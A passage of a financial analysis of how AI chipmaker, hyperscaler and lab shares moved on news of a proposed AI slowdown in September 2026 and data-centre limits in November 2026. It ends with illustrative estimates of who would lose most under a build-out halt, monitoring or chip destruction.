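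The market benchmark can also hide the effect, because AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500. The index fell by 4.36% on 5 November, probably mainly because of the news about data centres. With a beta of 2, Nvidia would be expected to fall by 8.7% that day, and it fell by 9.3%, which leaves only 0.6 percentage points to attribute to the news. Comparing groups of AI companies with one another is more informative, since their relative moves depend less on the benchmark.

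### 14 September: calls for slower development

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that labs have independent auditors and be allowed to cooperate on safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, expressed support.

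Asian markets reacted first. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reports that SoftBank lost 10.7% in Tokyo and that losses at Samsung and SK Hynix pulled South Korea's main index down by 3.3%. In New York, all 30 members of the chip index fell. *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives closing losses of 9.7% for Arm, more than 5% for Intel and Micron, and more than 4% for Broadcom and AMD. Corning and Coherent, which supply optical parts for data centres, fell further, by 13.7% and 12.7%. The same article, citing media reports, puts the chip supply chain's total loss of market value at more than $500 billion. If Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion at the time, its fall accounts for about a third of that loss.

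The best-known figures for the hyperscalers are from mid-morning, when Roytburg reported Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft up 1.6%, Meta up about 1.4% and Amazon down about 1.6%. Prices moved a good deal after that. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, was down 1.3% early in the day but closed only 0.6% lower.

Sector closing figures suggest that the gains at Alphabet and Meta lasted. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, which includes both companies, closed 2.79% higher. The two make up most of that sector's value, so together they almost certainly closed higher, and probably by more than they were up in the morning. Microsoft's sector, technology, lost 1.67%, but this is weaker evidence about Microsoft because the sector also includes Nvidia and most of the other chipmakers.

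There was plenty of other bad news for shares that day:

- The price of Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68, after an attack had put an important Saudi pipeline out of service.
- The yield on 10-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years, before falling back to 4.98%.
- Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday.
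- Bank of America gave investors disappointing news about its earnings.
- Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public.

Most of these explain the day's pattern badly. Expensive oil and higher interest rates hurt many kinds of companies, yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The bond yield ended only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's level. Software shares usually fall when rates rise, because much of the companies' profit lies far in the future, but that day they rose strongly, with Autodesk gaining 7.8% and Intuit 5.5%. Software companies had earlier lost value because investors feared AI competitors, so slower AI development would help them. iNews24's *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려* (2026) reports that a fund of software and cybersecurity shares beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record.

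The delayed OpenAI share sale is harder to rule out. It would make SoftBank wait longer to turn its largest holding into cash, which could explain much of SoftBank's fall even if investors expected no slowdown in AI development. CrowdStrike's 13.9% gain may also have another explanation. Amodei's essay had also warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, and investors may have bought security companies because of that warning rather than because they expected slower AI development.

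### Was spending in danger?

The rise in hyperscalers' shares fits Gil Luria's argument that they could stop building and keep earning from what they already own. It also fits a different view from Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is usually optimistic about AI companies. Ives argued that spending was not in danger. He said that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down.

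If Ives was right, chipmakers could expect to keep most of their orders, because other customers would replace the leading labs. Investors who sold shares in every company in the chip index evidently thought Luria's view might be more accurate.

Other analysts took positions in between. Bernstein, a research firm, argued that slower model development would not necessarily reduce spending on computing power. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) quotes Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS, who called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies but did not expect a fundamental slowdown, because the leading labs had only recently launched large infrastructure projects. He added that the industry could meet investors' expectations only if the build-out went extremely well. On that view, a modest disappointment could make chip shares fall a long way, because investors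 had already priced in years of rapid growth.

The fall did not last. On 21 September the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.26% to a record close, 3.6% above its level on 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026). Chip shares led the rise, and Intel gained 12.2% in a day. Renewed falls in bond yields and oil prices probably helped. Investors also had little reason by then to expect a binding slowdown, because no lab had announced a halt to training and President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

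A week is a short time to change one's view of long-term chip demand, so investors probably saw a small chance of a slowdown on 14 September and an even smaller one by 21 September. A 6% fall can reflect a 10% chance of losing 60%, so the size of a one-day move is weak evidence of how bad the event itself would be.

### 5 November: limits on data centres

The midterm elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Voters also approved local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction and elected candidates who favoured such restrictions. Unlike the labs' appeal in September, these results directly threatened the build-out, and politicians with the power to carry out that threat might do so.

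The first reaction, on Wednesday 4 November, was mixed. The Dow Jones index gained 3%, and the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite each gained more than 1%. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose because investors thought restrictions would reduce their spending and leave them with more cash, according to Times of Oman's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026), which cites CNN. But CoreWeave lost about a tenth of its value. This was the second day on which hyperscalers rose and companies that depend on the build-out fell, again for the reason Luria had given.

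On Thursday 5 November, the S&P 500 closed down 4.36%, the Dow 3.44% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.52%, the worst day for all three since the American tariff announcement of April 2025. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives closing losses of 9.3% for Nvidia, 17.3% for AMD and 9.8% for CoreWeave. The hyperscalers also fell, with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet losing between 2% and 4%. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment for data centres, fell 7.5%.

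The general economic news that day was good. Fewer Americans had claimed unemployment benefits, productivity had grown faster than economists expected, and the 10-year bond yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. This makes the fall easier to connect with the news about AI than it was on 14 September. Particular companies still had other causes for their losses. For instance, the reports of Microsoft's tighter oversight of Nebius and IREN could explain part of theirs.

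News reports put the day's total loss at from $2 trillion to more than $3 trillion. Most of the difference comes from measuring different groups of companies at different times.

| Reported loss | Companies covered, according to the report | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2 trillion | Nasdaq-100 | During trading |
| About $2.3 trillion | Nasdaq-100 | At the close |
| About $2.5 trillion | US stock market | After the close |
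| More than $3 trillion | Nasdaq Composite | Around midday |

The Nasdaq-100, which contains the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, closed 6.4% lower, so a loss of $2.3 trillion implies that its members had been worth about $36 trillion. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the largest figure, $3 trillion, reported when the Nasdaq Composite was down 5.2%. If that were the Composite's loss, its members would have been worth about $58 trillion, which seems too high because the Nasdaq-100 companies make up most of the Composite's value. A fall of a little over 4% in the whole American stock market, which was worth roughly $70 trillion, comes to about $3 trillion, so the figure may describe that instead. The $2.5 trillion figure may cover a narrower group, such as the S&P 500.

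These figures cannot be added together, because each includes Nvidia's loss. Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2025, and its shares closed 2.6% below that level on 5 November. Its loss on the day was therefore about $450 billion, or a fifth of the Nasdaq-100's total loss.

### CoreWeave's debt and the estimates of lost capacity

Investors in CoreWeave's debt were also worried. The cost of insuring it against default for five years reached a record high on 5 November, according to S&P Global data cited in The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

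This provides information that the fall in CoreWeave's share price does not, because slower growth alone would hurt shareholders but not lenders. Limits on new data centres would not stop CoreWeave's existing chips from earning rent, so lenders may have worried mainly about whether the company could refinance its debt.

Politics can explain only part of the fall in CoreWeave's share price, though. By 5 November its shares and those of Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October, when the Nasdaq Composite reached its record. Most of CoreWeave's fall came before the election, as higher interest rates made it harder for neoclouds to raise money. On 22 October, for example, CoreWeave lost 10% and the chip index 6.7% because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off (박, 2026, *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 기술주 급락…반도체지수 6.7% ↓*).

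UBS estimated that possible pauses in construction put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Ives, who had seen no danger to spending in September, now forecast that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would not be built, and that up to 20% could face a much longer wait for permission. He still expected large technology companies' capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, but thought its growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

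The estimates are not directly comparable, because UBS measured capacity in a single year and Ives counted sites. A few large campuses could make up much of the capacity but only a small part of the count. "At risk" also covers projects that would go ahead later or elsewhere. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said after the election that every hyperscaler was now considering whether to build outside the United States.

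If the United States gets about 72% of new capacity in 2028, the same as its share of the computing power sold since 2022, UBS's estimate implies that roughly a fifth of the world's additions are at risk, even if none of them move abroad. The production cap in the MIRI agreement could reduce chip sales by 60–80%. It would also apply in every member state, so moving a data centre from Texas to Spain would not avoid it. The limits that investors feared on 5 November were therefore a mild and partly avoidable version of a build-out halt.

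### The two days compared

The figures below are closing moves unless the table gives another time.

| Group | 14 September | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% | −5.5% |
| Chip index | −5.9% | Down as much as 11.2% during trading |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −9.3% |
| AMD | Down more than 4% | −17.3% |
| Broadcom | Down more than 4% | −10% |
| Neoclouds | Lower in the morning | CoreWeave −9.8%; Nebius −15% during trading |
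| Alphabet and Meta | Up 1.4% to almost 2% in mid-morning; their sector closed 2.8% higher | −2% to −4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% in mid-morning | −2% to −4% |
| Amazon | −1.6% in mid-morning | −2% to −4% |

Chipmakers lost more than the four hyperscalers in the table on both days. Oracle was an exception among the hyperscalers on 5 November, falling almost 7%, which fits its dependence on OpenAI and on borrowed money.

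The other hyperscalers fell on 5 November partly because almost everything did. Their losses of 2–4% were smaller than the S&P 500's. If their beta is 1.2, the market's fall alone would account for a drop of about 5.2%, so their abnormal returns were positive, between 1 and 3 percentage points. In an event study, the news would therefore appear to be good for most hyperscalers on both days. This result is somewhat suspect because the same news had pushed down the benchmark, but it does show that investors preferred hyperscalers to most other AI companies even while selling them.

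Limits on data centres might be worse for a hyperscaler than a slowdown among the labs. If models improve more slowly, Alphabet can build less but is still free to build wherever it has a customer, whereas a local ban on construction takes away that choice. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon have all sold computing capacity they have yet to deliver, and a delay could cost them that revenue while they still had to pay for chips they had already ordered. Building abroad or waiting longer for permits would add to their costs.

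The change between Wednesday and Thursday is harder to explain, because the election results had not changed. McCormick's comments on Wednesday may have made the restrictions seem more serious. Some investors may also have sold hyperscaler shares to cover losses elsewhere. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, described the week's moves as more of a knee-jerk reaction than a clear guide to how technology shares would do under a Democratic Congress. Whether hyperscaler shares rose or fell on any one day is probably weaker evidence than the fact that they repeatedly did better than chipmaker shares.

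That advantage does not always hold either. On 22 October, Meta lost about 7%, more than Nvidia, after saying that it planned to issue a new class of shares to help pay for AI. Amazon lost 4.6% and Alphabet 3.2%. Investors were worried then that the build-out would continue and cost too much, which is bad for the companies paying for it. On 14 September and 4 November they thought it might slow down, and Meta and Alphabet rose both times. Together, the three days support Luria's claim that hyperscalers' shareholders would welcome lower capex, at least if the companies' income did not fall with it.

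### DeepSeek in January 2025

Investors had already sold chipmakers once because they expected a drop in demand that never came. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to train. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. On 27 January its shares fell by 17%, and it lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The S&P 500 fell by only about 1.5%, and Meta, a large buyer of chips, gained nearly 2%.

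Nvidia's percentage loss was almost twice as large as on 5 November 2026, although no government had restricted anything. The fall was also a poor forecast, since hyperscalers went on to raise their capital spending and Nvidia's shares had regained their earlier price by June 2025. Cheaper AI may have increased demand for chips by making more uses affordable.

A binding limit could have a different result, because customers would be unable to respond by buying more. But the DeepSeek episode is a good reason not to treat a one-day fall as an estimate of a chipmaker's eventual loss.

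### The weeks after the election

Three weeks after the November fall, AI shares had still not recovered, whereas in September they had recovered within a week. On the morning of 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was down by as much as 4.7%, and The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) described an accelerating collapse in AI shares. By the close, the index was down only 0.6%. *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia still lost 3.9% and Micron 4.6%.

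By then Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion of market value since its October peak. Nearly half of that came after a scandal in which its board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive and then reinstated him. On 25 November the ratings firm S&P Global warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating over concerns about the board's independence and the company's reliance on Huang. Official figures published the same day showed inflation at 3.8%, which made another rise in interest rates more likely. No one can tell from Nvidia's share price how much of the November loss came from the limits on data centres.

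Anthropic's share price rose by more than a third in the following week. Few of its shares trade, so the rise may be weak evidence about the wider market, but it does suggest that investors were not expecting a training ban soon.

### Existing chips

In September the labs' leaders wanted to improve their models more slowly, and in November voters wanted fewer new data centres. Neither group proposed taking away chips that were already running. Luria's argument, which investors seem to have followed on 14 September and 4 November, depends on those chips continuing to earn money.

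If governments ordered the destruction of existing chips, hyperscalers would lose the income from them, and there would be no obvious reason for their shares to do better than Nvidia's. Nvidia has already been paid for most of those chips, while Alphabet owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The order of losses on 5 November could therefore be quite wrong as a guide to who would lose most from destruction, even if it is roughly right for a halt to the build-out.

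Share prices might be a poor measure of losses from relocation. Most of the clusters that would have to move under the MIRI agreement are small, and many probably belong to universities, private companies and public research centres. These owners have no listed shares, so their losses would not appear in any stock index. A listed neocloud with many small sites would be a better test, but investors had no reason on either day to think that CoreWeave might have to move its chips.

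## A worked estimate of how the losses divide

The cases so far use different measures, so it is hard to compare a neocloud's risk with Nvidia's. The estimate below covers all the groups in one calculation, in present-value dollars. It is an original illustration, not a forecast. Some inputs come from accounts and market prices, but others are guesses, so the ranges are wide.

### Market values and capex plans in November 2026

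The market values for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia on 20 November come from a Reuters (2026) report in the newspaper Al Bayan. Anthropic's value is based on the price of its share sale the day before, and OpenAI's is implied by SoftBank's accounts. The older values in the table come from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the capital spending plans that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta confirmed or revised in October.

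| Company | Market value | Date | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.72 trillion | 20 November | $170 billion |
| Alphabet | $3.44 trillion | 20 November | $195–205 billion |
| Nvidia | $3.40 trillion | 20 November | |
| Amazon | $2.27 trillion | Earlier in 2026 | $220 billion |
| Broadcom | $1.51 trillion | Earlier in 2026 | |
| Meta | $1.51 trillion | Earlier in 2026 | $135–145 billion |
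| TSMC | $1.50 trillion | Earlier in 2026 | |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 19 November | |
| OpenAI | $0.84 trillion | September | |
| Samsung | $0.84 trillion | Earlier in 2026 | |
| Micron | $0.43 trillion | Earlier in 2026 | |
| Oracle | $0.42 trillion | Earlier in 2026 | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |
| CoreWeave | $0.03 trillion | Mid-November | $37–39 billion |

The older values could be far off. Between the date of the Japanese table and 20 November, Nvidia lost 22% of its value and Microsoft gained 35%. The chipmakers' total leaves out AMD and SK Hynix, so it is too low.

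Spending forecasts for 2027 differ mostly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald thinks Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will likely spend a combined $1 trillion. S&P Global includes Oracle and SpaceX as well and expects more than $1.3 trillion, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies and leaves out SpaceX. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's forecast of $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027.

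### What Nvidia is worth without growth

An investor who wants a return of 10% a year should be willing to pay $10 for an income of $1 a year that lasts forever. This gives a simple way to split a share price. The existing business is worth its current yearly profit per share divided by 10%, and the rest is what investors pay for expected growth.

Nvidia earned $77.5 billion of operating income in the October quarter. After tax at 17%, that is $257 billion a year:

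**$257 billion ÷ 0.10 ≈ $2.57 trillion**

Growth therefore accounts for about $0.83 trillion of Nvidia's $3.4 trillion price, or 24%. That share depends heavily on the return investors want, rising from 6% if they want 8% a year to 37% if they want 12%. Applying the same method to Alphabet's operating income of about $40 billion a quarter puts growth at roughly 60% of its price.

Nvidia's figure looks low for a company whose revenue has just doubled. Investors probably doubt that it can keep earning this much, and in November they were also worried about its leadership. A chipmaker's current profit is less secure than a landlord's, because it has to sell new chips every quarter.

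How far Nvidia's sales would fall in a build-out halt depends on how many chips wear out and need replacing. The earlier estimate put replacement at 20–40% of current chip sales, and an estimate from Alphabet's accounts is similar. The servers and network equipment Alphabet was using in June had cost $148 billion, and it bought about $33 billion more in the next quarter. If all of this equipment lasts six years, replacing it would cost about $30 billion a year. Including all the assets Alphabet had not yet put to use raises that to $51 billion, though some of those assets are buildings. Alphabet now spends about $134 billion a year on such equipment, so replacement would take 23–38% of that.

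In the next table, Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls from the $107.6 billion it earned in the October quarter, while its other revenue, margin and operating expenses stay the same.

| Data-centre sales compared with the October quarter | Yearly profit after tax | Value of Nvidia | Fall from $3.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $257 billion | $2.57 trillion | 24% |
| Half | $123 billion | $1.23 trillion | 64% |
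| 40% (high estimate of replacement) | $97 billion | $0.97 trillion | 72% |
| 20% (low estimate of replacement) | $43 billion | $0.43 trillion | 87% |
| Zero | A loss | About zero | About 100% |

Nvidia would also have parts it could not use, because at replacement level it would need only $67–116 billion of the roughly $374 billion of supplies due by January 2029. If it had to pay for the rest and could not resell it, its value would fall to $0.13–0.71 trillion. A halt would therefore cost its shareholders about $2.4–3.3 trillion.

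### When a buyer gains from buying less

A company that cancels $100 of capex saves $100 but gives up whatever the equipment would have earned. It gains only if those earnings would have been worth less than $100, and Gil Luria's argument that a slowdown would help the hyperscalers depends on this being true.

Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about $65 of every $100 it spends on technical infrastructure goes on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years, and $35 on data centres, whose parts last from seven to 40 years. To repay the $65 over six years with a 10% return, the equipment must earn about $15 a year after running costs. The data centres must earn about $4 a year to give the same return if they last 20 years. The break-even point is therefore **$19 a year for every $100 of capex**. If a buyer had to pay suppliers $30 to cancel the purchase, it would save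 only $70, and the break-even point would fall to about $13.

Rental prices roughly indicate what new equipment earns, though they vary with the measure used. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual deals put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, an H100 rented out all year brings in $24,000. Suppose running costs take 30% of that, or $7,200. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, and adding its share of a building raises the investment to about $48,000. The owner then earns $35 a year for every $100 invested, nearly twice the break-even amount.

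At October's rental prices, a hyperscaler that cancelled an order would lose money. But buyers earn their return on the equipment over many years, and rents could easily fall in that time because the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every nine months. The break-even rent is about $1.87 an hour, 32% below the October price. A buyer that expects rents to average less than $1.87 over the equipment's life would be better off if everyone stopped building.

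The estimate for the five hyperscalers assumes average rents 20–40% below October's, which means earnings of $15–25 a year for each $100 invested. They plan to spend about $1.3 trillion on capex in 2027, and replacement would take $0.2–0.3 trillion, so a halt would cancel roughly $1 trillion a year. Over three years, the effect ranges from a gain of $0.5 trillion to a loss of $0.8 trillion.

Companies would gain the cash well before they lost the earnings. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and S&P Global does not expect the six companies it follows to recover until 2029. A halt could therefore ease a company's cash shortage even if it made the company less valuable in the long run.

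### Removing double counting

Chipmakers' sales are part of their customers' capex. TrendForce expects AI servers to bring in nearly $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Adding that to the $1.5 trillion of capex, for a total of $2.4 trillion, would count much of the server revenue twice, because cloud companies would pay it out of their capex.

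A cancelled order for $100 of servers shows how to avoid this. The servers would have earned the buyer $24 a year for six years, worth $105 today. The example assumes that Nvidia keeps all of the $100 except what it pays for parts, and that the cancellation saves its suppliers about half of their costs.

| | Gives up | Saves | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $105 of earnings | $100 | $5 |
| Nvidia | $100 of sales | $25 | $75 |
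| Suppliers | $25 of sales | $12 | $13 |
| Total | $230 | $137 | $93 |

The total loss is $93, and Nvidia bears most of it because its margin is so high. Adding up lost sales and lost earnings would give a figure more than twice as large.

Shareholdings between companies can cause the same error. Amazon and Google own about 28% of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns up to 27% of OpenAI. If a training ban wiped out the growth investors expect from both labs, about $0.4–0.5 trillion of the loss would fall on shareholders of these three hyperscalers. The estimate counts that amount under the labs, not the hyperscalers.

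Outside investors have a row in the results to show who pays in the end, but their loss is the companies' loss counted again.

### Losses by group and rule

The hyperscalers' losses depend partly on what their chips are worth now. The nine cloud companies that TrendForce follows spent about $465 billion on capex in 2025 and probably another $675 billion by the end of September 2026. If 65% of that went on servers and network equipment, as at Alphabet, they spent about $740 billion on such equipment. Subtracting depreciation and ordinary servers, and adding chips owned by others, puts the book value of the world's AI chips between $500 billion and $800 billion. The calculation uses $650 billion, of which the five hyperscalers own about $440 billion. In the earlier example of a server fleet with four years left, future earnings were worth 1.2 times book value. At the same ratio, the hyperscalers'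 existing chips are worth about $530 billion to them.

| Group | Monitoring in place | Build-out halt | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Existing chips earn up to a third less; up to half the halt's effect on new capex | Gain or loss on cancelled capex, as above | Existing chips lost, at 1 to 1.5 times book value; half to all of $240 billion of buildings lost; Alphabet and Meta lose 10–30% of their value through advertising; the halt's effect on new capex |
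| Neoclouds | Shareholders lose nothing or everything | Shareholders lose half or everything | Shareholders and lenders lose everything |
| Frontier labs | Growth value lost, or everything if compute contracts bind | A third to all of growth value lost | Everything lost except Anthropic's cash |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia's data-centre sales stay flat or halve; others lose 10–40% of their value | Nvidia's sales fall to replacement level; others lose 30–60% | Nvidia loses nearly everything; others lose 40–70% |

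The percentages for "Others" (Broadcom, TSMC, Samsung and Micron) and the 10–30% for advertising are guesses. Growth value is 60–73% of each lab's price, a range found earlier for Anthropic and applied here to OpenAI too. For the neocloud row, the whole group is assumed to have two to three times CoreWeave's share value and debt.

Monitoring comes with a training ban, while the halt leaves training legal on existing chips. Destruction covers every AI chip, with no compensation and no replacements allowed. Relocation uses the monitoring assumptions and also moves 1–5% of the world's chips. The results are in trillions of dollars, and a minus sign means a gain.

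| Loss in $ trillion | Monitoring in place | Relocation | Build-out halt | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | −0.3 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| Neoclouds | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Frontier labs | 1.4 to 2.3 | 1.4 to 2.3 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Chipmakers | 1.3 to 3.9 | 1.3 to 3.9 | 3.7 to 5.8 | 4.9 to 6.4 |
| Outside investors (the same losses again) | 2.7 to 6.6 | 2.7 to 6.6 | 3.7 to 8.4 | 7.7 to 12.1 |

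For monitoring and relocation, the investors' range is narrower than the sum of the rows, because some of the extremes cannot happen together. For example, if the labs' contracts bind, the labs lose more but the hyperscalers keep their rent.

Chipmakers lose the most under a halt or destruction. Under monitoring, the labs could lose as much as the chipmakers or more, because a training ban removes the labs' main reason to grow, while customers may keep buying chips to run existing models. The hyperscalers could gain under any rule except destruction. The neoclouds' losses are tiny compared with the other groups' losses, but their shareholders could lose their entire investment.

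Losses under relocation barely differ from those under monitoring because few chips would move. If moving a chip costs 10% of its book value and takes it offline for 90 days, moving 1–5% of the world's chips would cost $1–6 billion. Owners not listed in the table, such as universities, would probably bear most of that. A stricter rule that made every chip move would cost about $125 billion, roughly half of it from lost use during the move.

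### The five largest losers

The five hyperscalers are the five largest owners of AI chips by book value. They held 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, which translates to 68% of book value after adjusting for the lower cost of Google's TPUs. This is only approximate because Epoch AI does not intend its ownership figures for financial comparisons.

Market value gives a very different list. The right-hand side of the table uses the midpoint of each range for a build-out halt.

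| Rank | By book value of chips | Share | By market value lost in a halt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft | 19% | Nvidia | 47% |
| 2 | Alphabet | 18% | Anthropic | 12% |
| 3 | Amazon | 13% | Broadcom | 11% |
| 4 | Meta | 13% | TSMC | 11% |
| 5 | Oracle | 6% | OpenAI | 6% |
| Top five | | 68% | | 87% |

No company appears on both sides. Book value covers only chips a company still owns, so it misses nearly all of Nvidia's exposure. Market value depends on future profits, and a halt would stop the sales that produce most of Nvidia's profits.

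The 87% is probably too high, since the total leaves out AMD, SK Hynix, power companies and builders. It is much more certain that Nvidia would lose the most. Even the low end of its range is more than three times Anthropic's midpoint loss.

If governments destroyed chips, the ranking by book value would be a reasonable guide to who would claim compensation, although contracts could pass some of the loss to customers. The ranking by market value is better for predicting who would oppose a halt. Destroying the chips would also change the market-value ranking. Alphabet would probably come third, behind Nvidia and Anthropic, because it would lose chips and part of its advertising income.

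### Shareholders' losses and the cost to society

The totals in the table measure lost wealth, and society's loss could be larger or smaller. The fall of more than $2 trillion in Nvidia's market value in the autumn made its shareholders much poorer, but the world had just as many working chips as before. If investors had expected too much from AI, part of the lost wealth reflected profits that would never have been earned.

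Some expected profit would also come at a competitor's expense. If a better Claude model takes $10 billion of sales from OpenAI, Anthropic's shareholders gain that revenue, but customers gain only the improvement in the model. When a rule stops both labs, society loses the improvement, but most of the $10 billion would have gone to one lab or the other anyway. Companies not in the table might also gain, as software companies did on 14 September.

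Cancelled capex also frees workers and materials. On the assumptions above, $65 of every $100 goes on servers, but only about $8 of that pays for labour and materials, and the rest is profit for Nvidia and its suppliers. Most of the $35 spent on buildings pays for labour and materials. Cancelling $1 trillion of capex might therefore free around $400 billion of resources for other uses. Some would sit idle at first, and an electrician who loses a data-centre job in a small town may be out of work for months.

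Other losses don't appear in share prices. Users often get more value from an AI model than they pay for, and they would lose that extra value. Governments would lose tax revenue, about $53 billion a year from Nvidia alone at October's rate, and would also have to pay inspectors.

Share prices also leave out the benefit that the rule's supporters care about. MIRI's researchers want to prevent a catastrophe that could kill everyone, but an investor who agreed with them would have little reason to value Nvidia differently, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet. An $8 trillion loss to shareholders is therefore a poor argument against a treaty on its own, though it does help predict how hard some companies would fight one.

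### If governments phase the rule in

Delaying consolidation gives owners time to earn back what they paid. The table uses the same $100 of new servers, which would otherwise earn $24 a year for six years, and assumes a government destroys them after a delay. Nvidia's column shows how much of the $2.57 trillion value of its current profits the company would lose if its sales continued until the servers were destroyed and then stopped.

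| Delay | Owner's loss on $100 of servers | Nvidia's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $105 | $2.57 trillion |
| 120 days | $97 | $2.49 trillion |
| One year | $83 | $2.34 trillion |
| Two years | $63 | $2.12 trillion |
| Three years | $45 | $1.93 trillion |

A three-year delay cuts the owner's loss by 57% but Nvidia's by only 25%. The delay helps the owner more because its one set of machines would have worn out anyway, whereas Nvidia loses every sale it would have made afterwards. The 120 days in the MIRI agreement would not reduce either loss much.

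The owner's figure applies only to servers it already has. If it keeps buying during the delay, it will have new machines at risk on the final day. A longer delay also weakens the rule, because labs could keep training larger models in the meantime.

### If governments announce it early

Customers would stop ordering chips well before the rule took effect. At the rents and running costs above, an H100 takes 1.3 to 1.9 years to earn back its purchase price, so a buyer who expected the government to destroy its chips would have little reason to order with less time than that remaining. Even with three years' notice, Nvidia might have only one to two years of normal sales. It could still use some of the parts it had ordered, which would reduce the $260–310 billion it might otherwise pay for nothing.

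Share prices fall when consolidation is announced, so people who own shares that day bear most of the loss, and those who buy later pay a price that already allows for it. If rumours circulate for a long time beforehand, the loss spreads across everyone who owned shares during that time.

Some of the loss may already be in the price. Suppose investors on 20 November saw a 10% chance of a halt that would cost Nvidia 85% of its value. Its shares would then have been worth $3.72 trillion with no such risk:

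**$3.4 trillion ÷ (1 − 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ $3.72 trillion**

The full cost of the halt would be about $3.2 trillion, but only $2.9 trillion if measured from the market price. Measuring from the market price understates the loss because investors already partly expect the rule.

### If the remaining chips become more expensive to rent

In a build-out halt, demand would keep growing while the number of chips stayed fixed, so rents could rise. A 20% rise over four years would be worth about $150 billion to the five hyperscalers, and a 50% rise about $370 billion. The 20% rise would be enough to cancel their loss at the midpoint of the range. A neocloud would gain more slowly, because most of its rents are fixed until its contracts expire.

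The owners' gain would come from their customers, including the labs, so it would hardly change the total loss. Higher rents could also shift losses from owners to customers if governments destroyed only some chips. If they destroyed a quarter of the world's chips and rents rose by a third, owners as a group would collect as much rent as before, although an owner who lost all their chips would collect none.

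A training ban could push rents the other way by moving chips from research to ordinary use. Short-term prices are unlikely to show which effect would be stronger. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the rents of two closely related Nvidia chips moved in opposite directions in the last week of November, to $9.52 and $10.85 an hour.
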